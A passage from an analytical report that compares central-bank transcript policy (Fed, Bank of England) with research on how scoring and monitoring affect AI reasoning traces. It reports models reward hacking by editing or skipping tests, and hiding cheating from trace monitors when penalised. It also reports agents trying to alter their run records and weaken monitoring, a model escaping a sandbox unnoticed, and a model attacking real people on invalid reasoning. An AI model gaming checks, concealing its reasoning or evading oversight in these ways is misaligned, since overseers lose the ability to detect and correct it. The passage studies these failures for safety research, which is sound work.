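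The Bank's first session works like an official pre-meeting that all nine members attend. This removes one danger in the model by Swank and colleagues, in which two governors privately agree on a line and the absent president's information counts for less. Two members could still settle their differences before the Thursday session, but they have less reason to if they can speak freely in it.

### How long to wait

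Delaying publication should weaken the reputational pressure on members. Suppose a member values a better reputation 10 percent less for each year it is delayed. A transcript published after two months then exerts 98 percent as much pressure as one published immediately. The figure falls to 59 percent after five years, 43 percent after eight, and 35 percent after ten.

The wish to look competent encourages both preparation and conformity, so on this calculation a longer publication lag reduces both. To favour a longer lag, a central bank needs some reason to think that the lag reduces conformity more than it reduces preparation.

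Warsh suggested basing the publication lag on the length of the business cycle. Members should change their minds when the economy changes, but they may cling to what they said earlier if it becomes public while they are still raising or cutting rates. UK business cycles had lasted about six years on average since 1955, so a lag of that length would usually let the cycle finish. Readers would also know by then how the decision had turned out. That matters in Prat's theory, although his own example shows that experts may still pander to readers who can see the outcome. Warsh also gave some weight to financial cycles, which had averaged about 13 years, but he thought it probably unnecessary to wait that long.

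Warsh weighed this against accountability. MPC members had served about five years on average, and 40 percent had served five years or more. With a five-year lag, some would still be in office when their first transcripts appeared, but hardly any would be with an eight-year lag. The four members from outside the Bank can serve at most six years, so when their transcripts appear after eight, Parliament can normally no longer question them as members about what they said. Warsh hoped they would still care about their reputations after leaving.

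The Fed's record can't show which lag is best, because the Fed has tried only one. It suggests that five years is not long enough to remove the pressure, since newcomers took less part in the policy discussion even though publication was years away. Eight or ten years might protect them better, but comparing the Fed with the Bank of England or the Bank of Japan wouldn't prove it, because the three committees differ in size, customs and how members get their seats. No one has tested whether Greenspan was right to fear a two-month lag on the FOMC.

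### Names and summaries

The best evidence on attribution comes from Fehrler and Hughes's experiment with students in Zurich. Groups that had all the information they needed were always right when the observer saw only their decision. They made some mistakes when the observer also saw each vote, and about twice as many when the discussion was public too.

The ECB's rule is closest to the first arrangement, since it publishes neither votes nor named arguments. The Bank of England's first session is closer to the second, because members talk in private but the public soon learns how each one voted. Keeping the discussion private helped, but hiding the votes as well worked much better. Hiding both is the only design considered here that researchers have shown to keep discussion honest, and their subjects were students whose pay depended entirely on looking well informed.

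Publishing votes by name doesn't always lead real committees to agree. By 2014, about half of all MPC meetings had at least one dissenting vote, and colleagues had outvoted the Bank of England's governor nine times. Neither Greenspan nor Bernanke ever voted in the minority as chair of the FOMC. The Fed also publishes votes by name, so something else must explain the difference. Parliament holds MPC members individually accountable, while the FOMC answers to Congress as a committee, so an MPC member may gain more by showing independent judgement.

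The Bank has since made members even more visible by giving each member's views a separate paragraph in the minutes, a change Bailey (2025) announced in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*. These paragraphs appear with the decision, years before anyone can judge whether the reasoning was sound. On Prat's theory, publishing them at this point carries the greatest risk of conformity, but the immediate complaint in London has been that members conform too little. In June 2026 the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, said that members were focusing on their own views at the expense of the committee's collective view, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy* (2026). He blamed the Bank's decision to publish several economic scenarios instead of a single forecast, rather than the named paragraphs, though both changes draw attention to individuals.

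The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* record that investors were largely positive about the new format. Investors can find a paragraph about a member's views useful even if it omits what the member really thought. If the Bank keeps to its schedule, researchers cannot compare the first of these paragraphs with what members said at the meeting until January 2034.

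A summary without names gives members more protection, because if one of them proposes something foolish, readers learn only that the committee considered it. But someone has to decide what to leave out. MPC members agree their minutes line by line and can ask for changes to drafts that misrepresent them. This makes the minutes fairer to each member, but it also lets the committee make the debate look more orderly than it was.

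Summaries can preserve useful disagreement. Ortiz and Rodrigo found that the disagreement recorded in the FOMC's minutes improved forecasts of economic growth, while the disagreement in the transcripts did not. This is a good sign for Warsh's plan to cover the first session with minutes alone. But the finding doesn't show that members debate more freely when only a summary is kept, because the FOMC also produces transcripts of the same meetings.

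### Which session to protect

Hansen and colleagues approved of the Bank of England's design because it publishes the prepared part of the meeting but keeps the spontaneous part private, which is the kind of discussion newcomers at the Fed had withdrawn from.

But the two central banks arrange their meetings in opposite ways.

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Greenspan's FOMC | More prepared | More spontaneous |
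| Bank of England | More spontaneous, no transcript | More prepared, transcript after eight years |

If the Fed copied the British rule and stopped publishing its discussion of the economy, the evidence from Greenspan's time suggests it would lose the transcripts that probably encouraged preparation and keep the ones that probably discouraged debate. By the reasoning of Hansen and colleagues, the Fed should instead publish the economic discussion and keep the policy discussion private.

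This argument has weakened since the 1990s, because FOMC members now read prepared remarks in both parts of the meeting. Without a transcript, they might put their scripts away and discuss the economy more freely, as the MPC does, or they might keep reading. When Warsh wrote his review, about 15 people attended an MPC meeting, while an FOMC meeting had 19 participants and around 60 staff. Even without a transcript, a new Reserve Bank president nervous about asking a basic question would have to ask it in front of nearly 80 people.

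### Warsh returns to the Fed

Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026. In an interview that month, Ellen Meade, who compiled the first record of voiced dissent on the FOMC, wondered whether he might introduce the British rule there. He had said he wanted meetings to resemble a "family feud", and Meade thought he could propose that the Fed stop recording the first day of its meetings or stop publishing that day's transcripts. The interview appears in Hays's *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*.

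Meade was speculating, not describing a Fed proposal, and she wasn't sure the Fed needed the change. She had worked there until 2021 and remembered wide-ranging meetings where people seldom interrupted but often had strong views, which they kept discussing over coffee. She accepted that the meetings had become more scripted after the transcripts came out, but she thought people could still debate with prepared statements. Her view is milder than her 2008 study with Stasavage might suggest.

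Meade expected Warsh would need at least a show of hands from the committee, and perhaps a formal vote. She also thought he would have to consult Congress, because he would be taking away part of a record the public now receives. She would not shorten the five-year lag.

The Fed doesn't appear to have changed its transcript rule since then, but Warsh has reduced what the public learns soon after a meeting. His first policy statement gave no hint of what the Fed might do next, Rugaber reported. In June he set up five task forces on the Fed's operations and declined to commit to holding press conferences (Cortright, 2026, *Warsh Sets Up Five Task Forces To Make Changes*). He was still holding them in October.

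Some of this fits his advice to the Bank of England. In 2014 he urged the MPC to cut its meetings from twelve a year to eight to give members and staff more time to think, and he is now reducing the number of FOMC meetings that set interest rates. But he also told the Bank to explain every decision promptly in about half a dozen paragraphs, including how it would respond to new information, and the Fed's June statement was far shorter.

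Former officials have criticised the combination. William English, a former director of the Fed's monetary affairs division, argued that communication matters more when meetings are further apart, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026). Donald Kohn warned that markets can't adjust in advance to worries that the Fed never voices. They are concerned about investors, whereas the transcript rule mainly affects what members are willing to say to one another, so a chair could publish less on decision day without making the meeting more candid.

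Meade said that nobody would necessarily know whether keeping the first day of meetings private made a difference until the Fed tried it. Even then it would be hard to tell, because if the Fed stopped recording that day, researchers could no longer count questions and interruptions and would have to rely on the minutes and members' memories.

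## What scoring and observation do to AI reasoning traces, 2025 and 2026

Developers can study AI models more directly than economists can study a committee. They can keep a model's trace under every condition, compare it with a separate log of the model's actions, and train two copies of a model that differ only in whether anyone scores the trace. Experiments of this kind, one of them unplanned, suggest that penalising statements of bad intent in a trace can remove those statements without stopping the misbehaviour. There is less evidence about what happens to a trace when a model is only informed that someone is reading it.

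### What a monitor gains from the trace

Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), made the case for reading traces in 2025. Traces can help developers catch misbehaviour. They can also show that a model is only pretending to have the goals its developers want, even if it has done nothing wrong yet, or that a test is faulty, for instance when a model fails a task because the test software is broken.

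OpenAI had measured part of this benefit earlier that year, while training its most advanced model at the time. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe programming tasks in which the model had to add a feature so that the code passed a set of automatic tests. Instead, the model found two shortcuts that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking.

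The researchers used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, as the monitor. One version saw only the monitored model's actions and final output, while the other also saw its reasoning trace.

| | Monitor without the trace | Monitor with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Share of early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
| Share of skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
| Share of both shortcuts caught | 60% | 95% |
| Share of alarms that matched either shortcut | 81% | 77% |

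In 1,000 cases, the first monitor would miss about 400 and the second about 50. The last row makes both monitors look worse than they were, because some of the other alarms were for real hacks of a different kind.

The 95 percent figure applies only to two very common hacks, which the researchers could count afterwards with a simple text search. They noticed one of the two on their own at about the same time the monitor flagged it. They rarely came across a hack that the monitor had missed, but they did not look systematically, so the monitor's detection rate for rarer hacks is unknown.

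Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile because several changes in how developers train models could make traces less informative. Baker and colleagues described ordinary reasons why developers might want to train the traces directly. Short traces cost less to produce, and a company that shows traces to its customers will want them to follow its content rules. Developers may also want to penalise a model for planning to cheat, in the hope of stopping it from cheating.

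### Penalising bad intentions

Baker and colleagues tested this idea on a less advanced model. They gave it small programs that failed some tests and rewarded it if every test passed. The model could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones.

There was good reason to expect a penalty to work, because a model's trace influences what it does next. If it has just written that a task seems hard and it might skip some tests, skipping them is a natural continuation. Training that makes such sentences rarer might therefore make the cheating rarer too.

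The penalty helped at first. After a small amount of training, the penalised model was more capable than one trained without the penalty, and it cheated no more often. With further training, it learned to evade the monitor. It still cheated at a significant rate, but its traces looked harmless and did not discuss the cheating.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same penalty could produce both results. Suppose a genuine repair passes the tests 40 percent of the time, while cheating always passes. The model earns one point for a pass and loses points if the monitor detects a plan to cheat.

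| Average score | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine repair | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheating with the plan in the trace | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Cheating with no plan in the trace | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the model nearly always writes down its plan before it cheats. With a penalty of 1, genuine repairs then score better than its usual cheating, so training makes repairs more common. But eventually the model cheats without writing down the plan. Those attempts score highest of all, so training makes them more common too. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because the monitor finds nothing in them to penalize.

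Editing a test so that it always passes is also easy, and a model can probably do it without much written planning. Korbak and colleagues would call this propensity, meaning that the model tends to write out its reasoning but doesn't have to. The experiment shows that a penalty can remove that tendency. It provides much weaker evidence about long and difficult schemes, for which a model might need the trace as working memory.

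### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google reported a similar result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa gave this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Over the course of training:

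- words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the traces;
- features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in the solutions;
- the share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

To roughly estimate the change in the number of hacks from these figures, suppose there were 100 at the start and that hacks increased as much as the features associated with them.

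| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned in the trace | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. Hacking-related words fell much more, which suggests that many traces that still mentioned a hack did so more briefly. A developer who tracked only the words would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter.

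Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scorer could no longer see the model's reasoning. The model mentioned hacks about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the mentions, though it comes from one pair of runs.

The penalty may not have caused the extra hacking. In OpenAI's study, hacking also increased steadily in the model trained without a penalty on its trace, because hacking earned reward. In both studies, penalised traces became a worse guide to how much the model hacked.

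### Scoring only the answer

Scoring only the answer, and not the trace, can still change the trace in at least two ways.

First, scoring answers can affect traces because the same parameters produce both. Suppose a developer trains a model to give answers that score well, and the scorer marks down any mention of cheating. Training adjusts the parameters to make such mentions rarer in answers, which can make them rarer in traces as well.

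The second route exists because the model writes the trace before the answer, and the trace affects the answer. Training on the answer therefore also favours traces that tend to lead to high-scoring answers. Suppose the answer mentions a shortcut 60 percent of the time when the trace discusses it, and 10 percent of the time when the trace doesn't. If the scorer sees only the answer and rejects any that mentions a shortcut, traces that discuss the shortcut are rewarded 40 percent of the time, and traces that don't are rewarded 90 percent of the time. Training will then make traces that discuss the shortcut less common.

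The two routes can operate together, but they call for different precautions. Using separate parameters to produce the trace and the answer would block the first route but not the second, because silent traces would still lead to higher-scoring answers.

Both problems depend on what the scorer rewards. If a program checks only whether a calculation is correct, making the trace look innocent doesn't raise the model's score. The danger is greater when a person or another model judges whether the answer looks honest, safe or polite, because a trace that looks that way may make the model more likely to produce an answer that does too.

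Human raters can also put pressure on reasoning traces without meaning to. If they can see the traces when they compare answers, an objectionable trace may lead them to rate a good answer lower. Developers often train an automatic scorer to imitate these ratings. The scorer then carries some of the raters' dislike into later training, even if it is given only the answers.

Even using a monitor to repair tests can put pressure on reasoning traces, though much less than a direct penalty does. Each time the monitor finds a hack, the developer closes the loophole, so only the hacks the monitor missed remain. Over several rounds, this could favour models whose traces reveal less. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it.

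### When traces stay readable

Traces seem to stay informative even after a great deal of training. In the OpenAI study, the unpenalised model cheated more often over time but also wrote about its plans more openly. This made the cheating easier to detect, and by the end an unchanged monitor that read only the trace, not the code, caught nearly all of it.

Baker and colleagues suggest this is because models first learn to write from human text, so a plan in ordinary language is likely to be the most useful preparation for an answer. If training rewards only success, it strengthens the plans that lead to success and leaves them readable. Korbak and colleagues make a similar argument and add that people can understand these traces by default, though this may not always be true.

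This suggests that a trace stays informative only if the model benefits from writing down the steps that matter and cannot earn a higher reward by leaving them out. The second condition held in the unpenalised runs at OpenAI and Google but failed in the penalised runs. On this account, some rewards applied to a trace are less harmful than others. For example, a model can earn a bonus for writing in English without concealing anything, but it may be able to avoid a penalty for mentioning a hack by leaving the hack out of the trace.

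A penalty for length is harder to classify, because the model might drop only repetition or might drop the one sentence in which it decided to cheat. Baker and colleagues were watching for problems caused by shorter traces but had not found any in practice.

The first condition could also fail without anyone penalising the trace. Earlier research found that language models trained only on outcomes can drift from readable English, and developers now use far more of this training. Researchers are also exploring designs that let a model reason at length in its internal states, so that it might not need to write down any of its thoughts.

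### Models that know about the monitor

Scoring isn't the only possible influence on a trace. Models that have learned that somebody monitors their traces can become less revealing.

According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, OpenAI has found that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, write noticeably less reasoning when it tells them that a monitor is watching. This is closer to a test of observation alone than the penalty experiments are, because OpenAI changed what it told the agents. Earlier training might still have taught them to react this way.

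A shorter trace isn't necessarily less candid. The agents might have left out false starts and repetition, or the considerations that drove their decisions. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether monitors also caught less misbehaviour when the agents knew they were being monitored.

Models can also suspect that they are being watched without being told. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

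Such suspicions make test results harder to trust. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, researchers can't be sure that its good behaviour will carry over to ordinary use. A model might also be more or less candid in a test than in ordinary use.

The 96 percent figure also depends on the model writing down its suspicions, because that is how the researchers learned of them. A later model that scored 20 percent might be less suspicious, or it might be just as suspicious but not write it down. A lower figure would therefore be reassuring only if researchers had other evidence of what the model suspected, such as its internal activations.

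### Reasons that don't hold up

Most of these experiments concern what traces leave out. An incident at AISI in July 2026 raised the possibility that a trace can also contain false reasons. During a test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they trust. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test.

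Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

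A monitor reading such a trace would have to notice that a harmless-sounding explanation for a harmful act was wrong, which is much harder than noticing a plan to cheat. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat undesirable behaviour as serious evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

It is less clear that the model was uncandid. People sometimes talk themselves into a convenient belief and then act on it sincerely, and something similar may happen in a model. Its answers to direct questions show that it could produce the correct conclusion when asked, but not that this conclusion played any part in the original run. If it didn't, the trace may be an accurate record of the model's bad reasoning.

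### Measuring monitorability

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence, including its reasoning trace. By this definition, a model with an uninformative trace can still be fairly monitorable if its misbehaviour leaves obvious signs on a computer system.

The table below lists several ways to measure monitorability or something related to it. Korbak and colleagues proposed the first four, and OpenAI and AISI have since studied the fifth.

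| Measure | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Ask another model how clear and coherent a trace is | A clear trace can leave out what matters |
| Reasoning without a trace | Set problems that the model must solve without written working | Tests what a model could keep out of its trace, not what it does keep out |
| Causal relevance | Change the trace and see whether the answer changes | A trace can affect the answer and still be incomplete |
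| Success of a monitor | Count how much known misbehaviour a monitor catches in a test | May not apply to misbehaviour that nobody has thought of |
| Controllability | Ask the model to follow instructions about what its trace contains | Tests an ability, not how often the model uses it |

The fourth measure is the most direct, but its results depend on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of runs with a hack and wrongly flags 5 percent of runs without one. If half of 10,000 runs contain a hack, 95 percent of its alarms will be correct. If only ten do, it will catch nine or ten and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about 2 percent of its alarms will be correct. OpenAI's monitor looked precise partly because the two shortcuts it had to detect were so common.

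A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if the developer can handle each one easily, for instance by having the model try the task again, but it may be useless if every alarm takes an hour of an expert's time. Korbak and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy alone can't show whether a monitor is good enough to rely on.

Researchers also need to know how well a monitor works against a model that is trying to evade it. A test in which the model has no reason to hide anything may overestimate how much the monitor would catch when the model does have a reason.

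### How much models can leave unwritten

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) focuses on two of the indirect measures, controllability and reasoning without a trace. They indicate whether a model could keep something out of its trace. If a model can closely control its trace while it reasons, it might be able to leave out the steps a monitor most needs to see. If it can solve a problem without writing anything, it doesn't need the trace as working memory.

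The study found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also reason better without a trace, and that some design changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

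If that is right, monitorability could decline even at a company that never scores a trace. Better text prediction is one of the main things developers want from a larger model, so they can't easily give it up to keep the traces informative.

AISI's tests suggest that models have quickly become better at reasoning without a trace. AISI gave models mathematical problems and asked for answers with no written working. It rated each problem by how long it would take a student who does well in mathematics competitions. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take more than about 6 minutes.

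These are estimates of difficulty, not how long the model took. They also come from mathematics, and an agent trying to sabotage a company's software over several days would have to keep track of many more things. Still, Korbak and colleagues had most confidence in tasks that a model can't do without writing, and a jump from 6 minutes to 40 shrinks that group.

The evidence on controllability is more mixed. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, but still have trouble doing so consistently in traces of tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models explicitly told to leave content out, and it has no figures for how often models do so in ordinary use.

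In October 2026 Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, had more control over its trace than any current one, so controllability hasn't simply risen with each new model. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the benchmark that measures controllability didn't exist yet. Another researcher, Rauno Arike, replied that the model seemed to be an outlier in several ways. One unusual model suggests that the details of training matter as well as general ability, though it doesn't disprove OpenAI's explanation.

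### Where monitorability stands at the end of 2026

Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI has reported a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening. They had expected this since at least May, but some changes have come faster than they anticipated.

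Traces still reveal a good deal, sometimes including attempts to weaken monitoring. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of work inside the company. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. This is encouraging, though developers are more likely to learn of attempts that an agent wrote down.

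A model can also become better behaved and harder to monitor at the same time. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raised this possibility when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 runs and a monitor catches 95 percent of the cases. A new model misbehaves in only 5 of every 10,000 runs, but the monitor catches 60 percent. Undetected cases rise from 0.5 to 2, although the new model misbehaves half as often. The developer sees only the detected cases, which fall from 9.5 to 3, and might overestimate the improvement.

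According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced model typically monitors another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires a lot of reasoning. But it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse on its own, and expects that monitors may reliably catch fewer kinds of misbehaviour in future.

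## What the Fed record predicts for monitored models, and where the comparison fails

FOMC members and AI models both leave a record of reasoning that others may read, so the committee's experience after 1993 may help predict how monitored models behave. The economists who studied the FOMC made no forecasts about AI, so the six predictions below are extrapolations from their findings. The verdicts on these predictions rest on a small number of experiments.

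| Prediction from the committee evidence | Verdict for models |
|---|---|
| Consequences attached to a record matter more than the recording | Supported, with one clear exception |
| Traces become more polished and less exploratory before they become false | Mostly contradicted |
| Decisive reasoning moves to where nobody reads | Partly supported |
| Observation also improves the work | Untested for observation alone, supported briefly for scoring |
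| The effect is strongest where the reasoner must react to a stated preference | Untested |
| Reasoners with the most to prove change most | Untested |

### How the predictions fare

Storing a reasoning trace can't change what a model writes in it unless the model's instructions or training reflect that the trace is stored. Penalizing what the trace says clearly can change it. At both OpenAI and Google, such a penalty made mentions of cheating rarer but didn't stop the cheating.

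Telling a model about a monitor has had mixed effects. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions containing a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and counted how often their written reasoning mentioned the hint. They mentioned it 21 percent of the time when told nothing about monitoring, and 22 percent when the instructions said someone was monitoring and logging their reasoning. In a separate test, the figure rose from 33 to 39 percent with a warning that the monitor would flag hidden influences, but with roughly 220 answers in each group, chance could easily produce that gap. Seven of the 11 were ordinary chat models, so much of the text was an explanation written for the user rather than a private trace.

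OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a test where researchers told the model to break into a decoy storage system. A monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack when the instructions didn't mention monitoring. When the instructions did mention it, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and some successful attacks had no trace at all. The traces were therefore less revealing as well as shorter. But when researchers instructed the same model to answer questions wrongly on purpose, telling it about the monitoring made little difference to how often the monitor caught it.

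The wording of the notices may explain part of this. In the notice, Mehta also asked the models to make sure their writing accurately reflected their reasoning. In the break-in test, OpenAI also told the model that the monitor never saw the model's actions or outputs, which in effect told it where it could act without being monitored. But the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that the wording mattered.

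The prediction about polish is less accurate. FOMC members began to read from scripts, but traces have become rougher. The UK's AISI found that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a more compressed style than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with more unclear phrases. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the traces in one of its incident reports, presumably because readers couldn't follow the originals. Compressed traces may still resemble scripts in leaving out false starts.

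In coding tasks that the models couldn't complete within the rules, GPT-6 Astra often described its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. Astra's wording is closer to the committee's blandness, though OpenAI doesn't think the euphemism was necessarily deliberate. Euphemism falls somewhere between omission and falsehood, but these tests can't show whether it comes first because they compare two models rather than following one over time.

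The break-ins without a trace give some support to the idea that reasoning moves out of sight, but they don't prove it. Written reasoning can fall without an equal amount of hidden reasoning replacing it. The model may not have needed to think for long.

At the FOMC, newcomers brought more data to the economic discussion once they knew about the transcripts. The nearest parallel is OpenAI's earlier finding that a model with a penalty on its trace was at first more capable than one without, but that was an effect of scoring. Mehta tested observation alone and found almost no difference in accuracy, which was 43.6 percent without a notice and 44.1 percent with one. However, Mehta's multiple-choice questions left little room for preparation, whereas FOMC members had weeks between meetings. A fairer test would let a model decide how much evidence to gather before answering, and check whether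 a notice led it to gather more.

FOMC newcomers seem to have conformed most in the policy discussion, where Greenspan had already said what he wanted. Mehta's models likewise followed hints most often when the hint was the belief of a usually reliable user. They followed that kind 45 percent of the time, but they followed hints that cited a textbook almost as often, at 41 percent, and each figure rests on about 110 questions. Mehta also writes in the abstract that models reported the user's belief least often of the seven kinds of hint, but in the results they reported three other kinds less often.

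OpenAI found a similar pattern in a test called Patient Opinion. Changing a health question, presumably by adding a patient's view, shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, while the trace contained what looked like an independent reason. A committee member who had just heard Greenspan's proposal might likewise shift toward it and give a seemingly independent reason. These results suggest that a stated preference can sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. But neither experiment varied whether the model was observed, so they can't show that observation makes the problem worse.

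It is hard to say which models correspond to FOMC newcomers, the members with the most to prove. OpenAI saw GPT-6 Astra try to evade a monitor in some cases merely because it knew about the monitor, and did not see this in the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also has much more control over what it writes, which is a simpler explanation than a need to impress. The closest equivalent of a newcomer may be a model early in training, when its attempts still vary a lot and rewards can easily change its habits, though this is speculative.

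### One decision in three settings

Suppose the chair of a central bank wants to raise the interest rate by a quarter point. A Reserve Bank president would rather wait because hiring has stopped in her district, but she agrees to the increase because the chair wants it. An AI model that drafts recommendations receives the same figures and a note of the chair's preference, and it recommends the increase because of the note. The table gives invented examples of what each might say or write.

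| | The president at the meeting | The model in its trace |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | "Hiring has stopped in my district. I'd wait, but I'll go along with the chair." | "Hiring has stopped, which favours waiting. The chair wants a rise, so recommend a rise." |
| Observed | "Hiring in my district fell 0.4 percent last quarter. Inflation is 3 percent. I support the rise." | Perhaps the same as above, or just "Inflation is 3 percent. Recommend a rise." |
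| Observed, with a penalty for admitting deference | "Inflation is 3 percent, and that persuades me." | "Inflation is 3 percent, which favours a rise." |

When people can read her words, the president is better prepared and less candid. She has looked up a hiring figure, but she no longer mentions that she would wait. It is harder to predict how the model responds to being observed, because the experiments have produced conflicting results.

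A penalty for admitting to following the chair would make the president and the model sound alike, but for different reasons. If the president's directors refused to reappoint anyone who admitted it, she could foresee this and change what she says at the next meeting. The model's trace would change because training had repeatedly lowered the score of traces that mention the chair.

Researchers can still test what influenced a model's recommendation by changing its input and rerunning it, which they can't do with an FOMC meeting. They can run the model 1,000 times with the original note and 1,000 times with a note that the chair wants to wait. If it recommends a rate rise 90 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second, the chair's preference strongly affects the recommendation, even if it appears in none of the traces.

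### Reputation and training reward

The president in this example acts on how she expects people to judge her, whereas training just makes the kinds of attempts that score well more common.

Training may therefore change a trace slowly at first and then quickly. Suppose one cheating attempt in 1,000 is initially silent, meaning that the trace contains no written plan to cheat, and each round of training doubles the ratio of silent attempts to open ones. The silent share is about 3 percent after five rounds, about half after ten, and 97 percent after fifteen. A developer who checked after five rounds might wrongly conclude that the penalty had done no harm.

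The change may also last longer in a model than in a Fed official. A Reserve Bank president who guards her words in the meeting can still speak freely over lunch. Training alters the model's parameters, so a habit of leaving things out could carry over to settings where nobody is monitoring or scoring the trace.

The audiences also differ. In the career-concerns models, outsiders allow for what people might be hiding. In the model by Swank and colleagues, for instance, the public lowers its opinion of the members when they leave the rate unchanged, because it knows they may have disagreed. An automatic scorer that deducts points only for mentions of cheating gives full marks to every trace that doesn't mention it, until a developer changes the rule. This suggests that a crude penalty in training could encourage silence more strongly than an alert public would.

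Some recent behaviour does look like foresight. GPT-6 Astra's traces sometimes contain passages about how somebody will grade or monitor the work, and OpenAI found that these became slightly more common during training. But OpenAI measured this by having another model interpret the traces, and it warns that this method can't establish cause. A passage about grading may or may not affect what the model does next.

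The comparison also doesn't account for what may be the biggest change of 2026. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra gained more control over its reasoning trace during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant part of the training graded the traces directly. If that is right, Astra became better able to leave things out without being penalized for including them. Career-concerns models don't predict this, because in them people become less candid only when they have something to gain from it.

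### Reasoning that has to be written down

FOMC members speak mainly to inform and persuade one another. A Reserve Bank president can work out her view of the economy before a meeting and never mention it, and her silence doesn't impair her thinking. But on hard tasks a model uses its trace as working memory, as Korbak and colleagues point out, so it can't leave all of its reasoning out of the trace and still succeed.

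OpenAI tested how much a model could hide in this way. It gave GPT-6 Astra a programming job and told it to secretly solve an unrelated mathematics problem and hide the answer in the code. The problems normally took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. (A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.) The model solved some of them, but a monitor that could see both its trace and its actions always noticed the mathematics. This suggests that a model would find it harder to conceal a long and difficult scheme than a simple wish to agree with the chair, a constraint that no committee faces.

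The monitor had an advantage because its instructions were to look for irrelevant mathematics. A monitor in ordinary use has to recognise misbehaviour that nobody has described to it.

Complexity can also make a model's actions easier to detect. In a simulation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to break out of a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked only its actions. In the most weakly protected version, 45 percent of the attempts it carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But 凤凰网科技 reports that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

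A model may still be able to write out all the reasoning a task requires without revealing what a monitor needs to see. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes this case in its title. A difficult programming task might take 10,000 words of reasoning, but the decision to cheat on one part of it takes only one sentence, which the model can easily omit.

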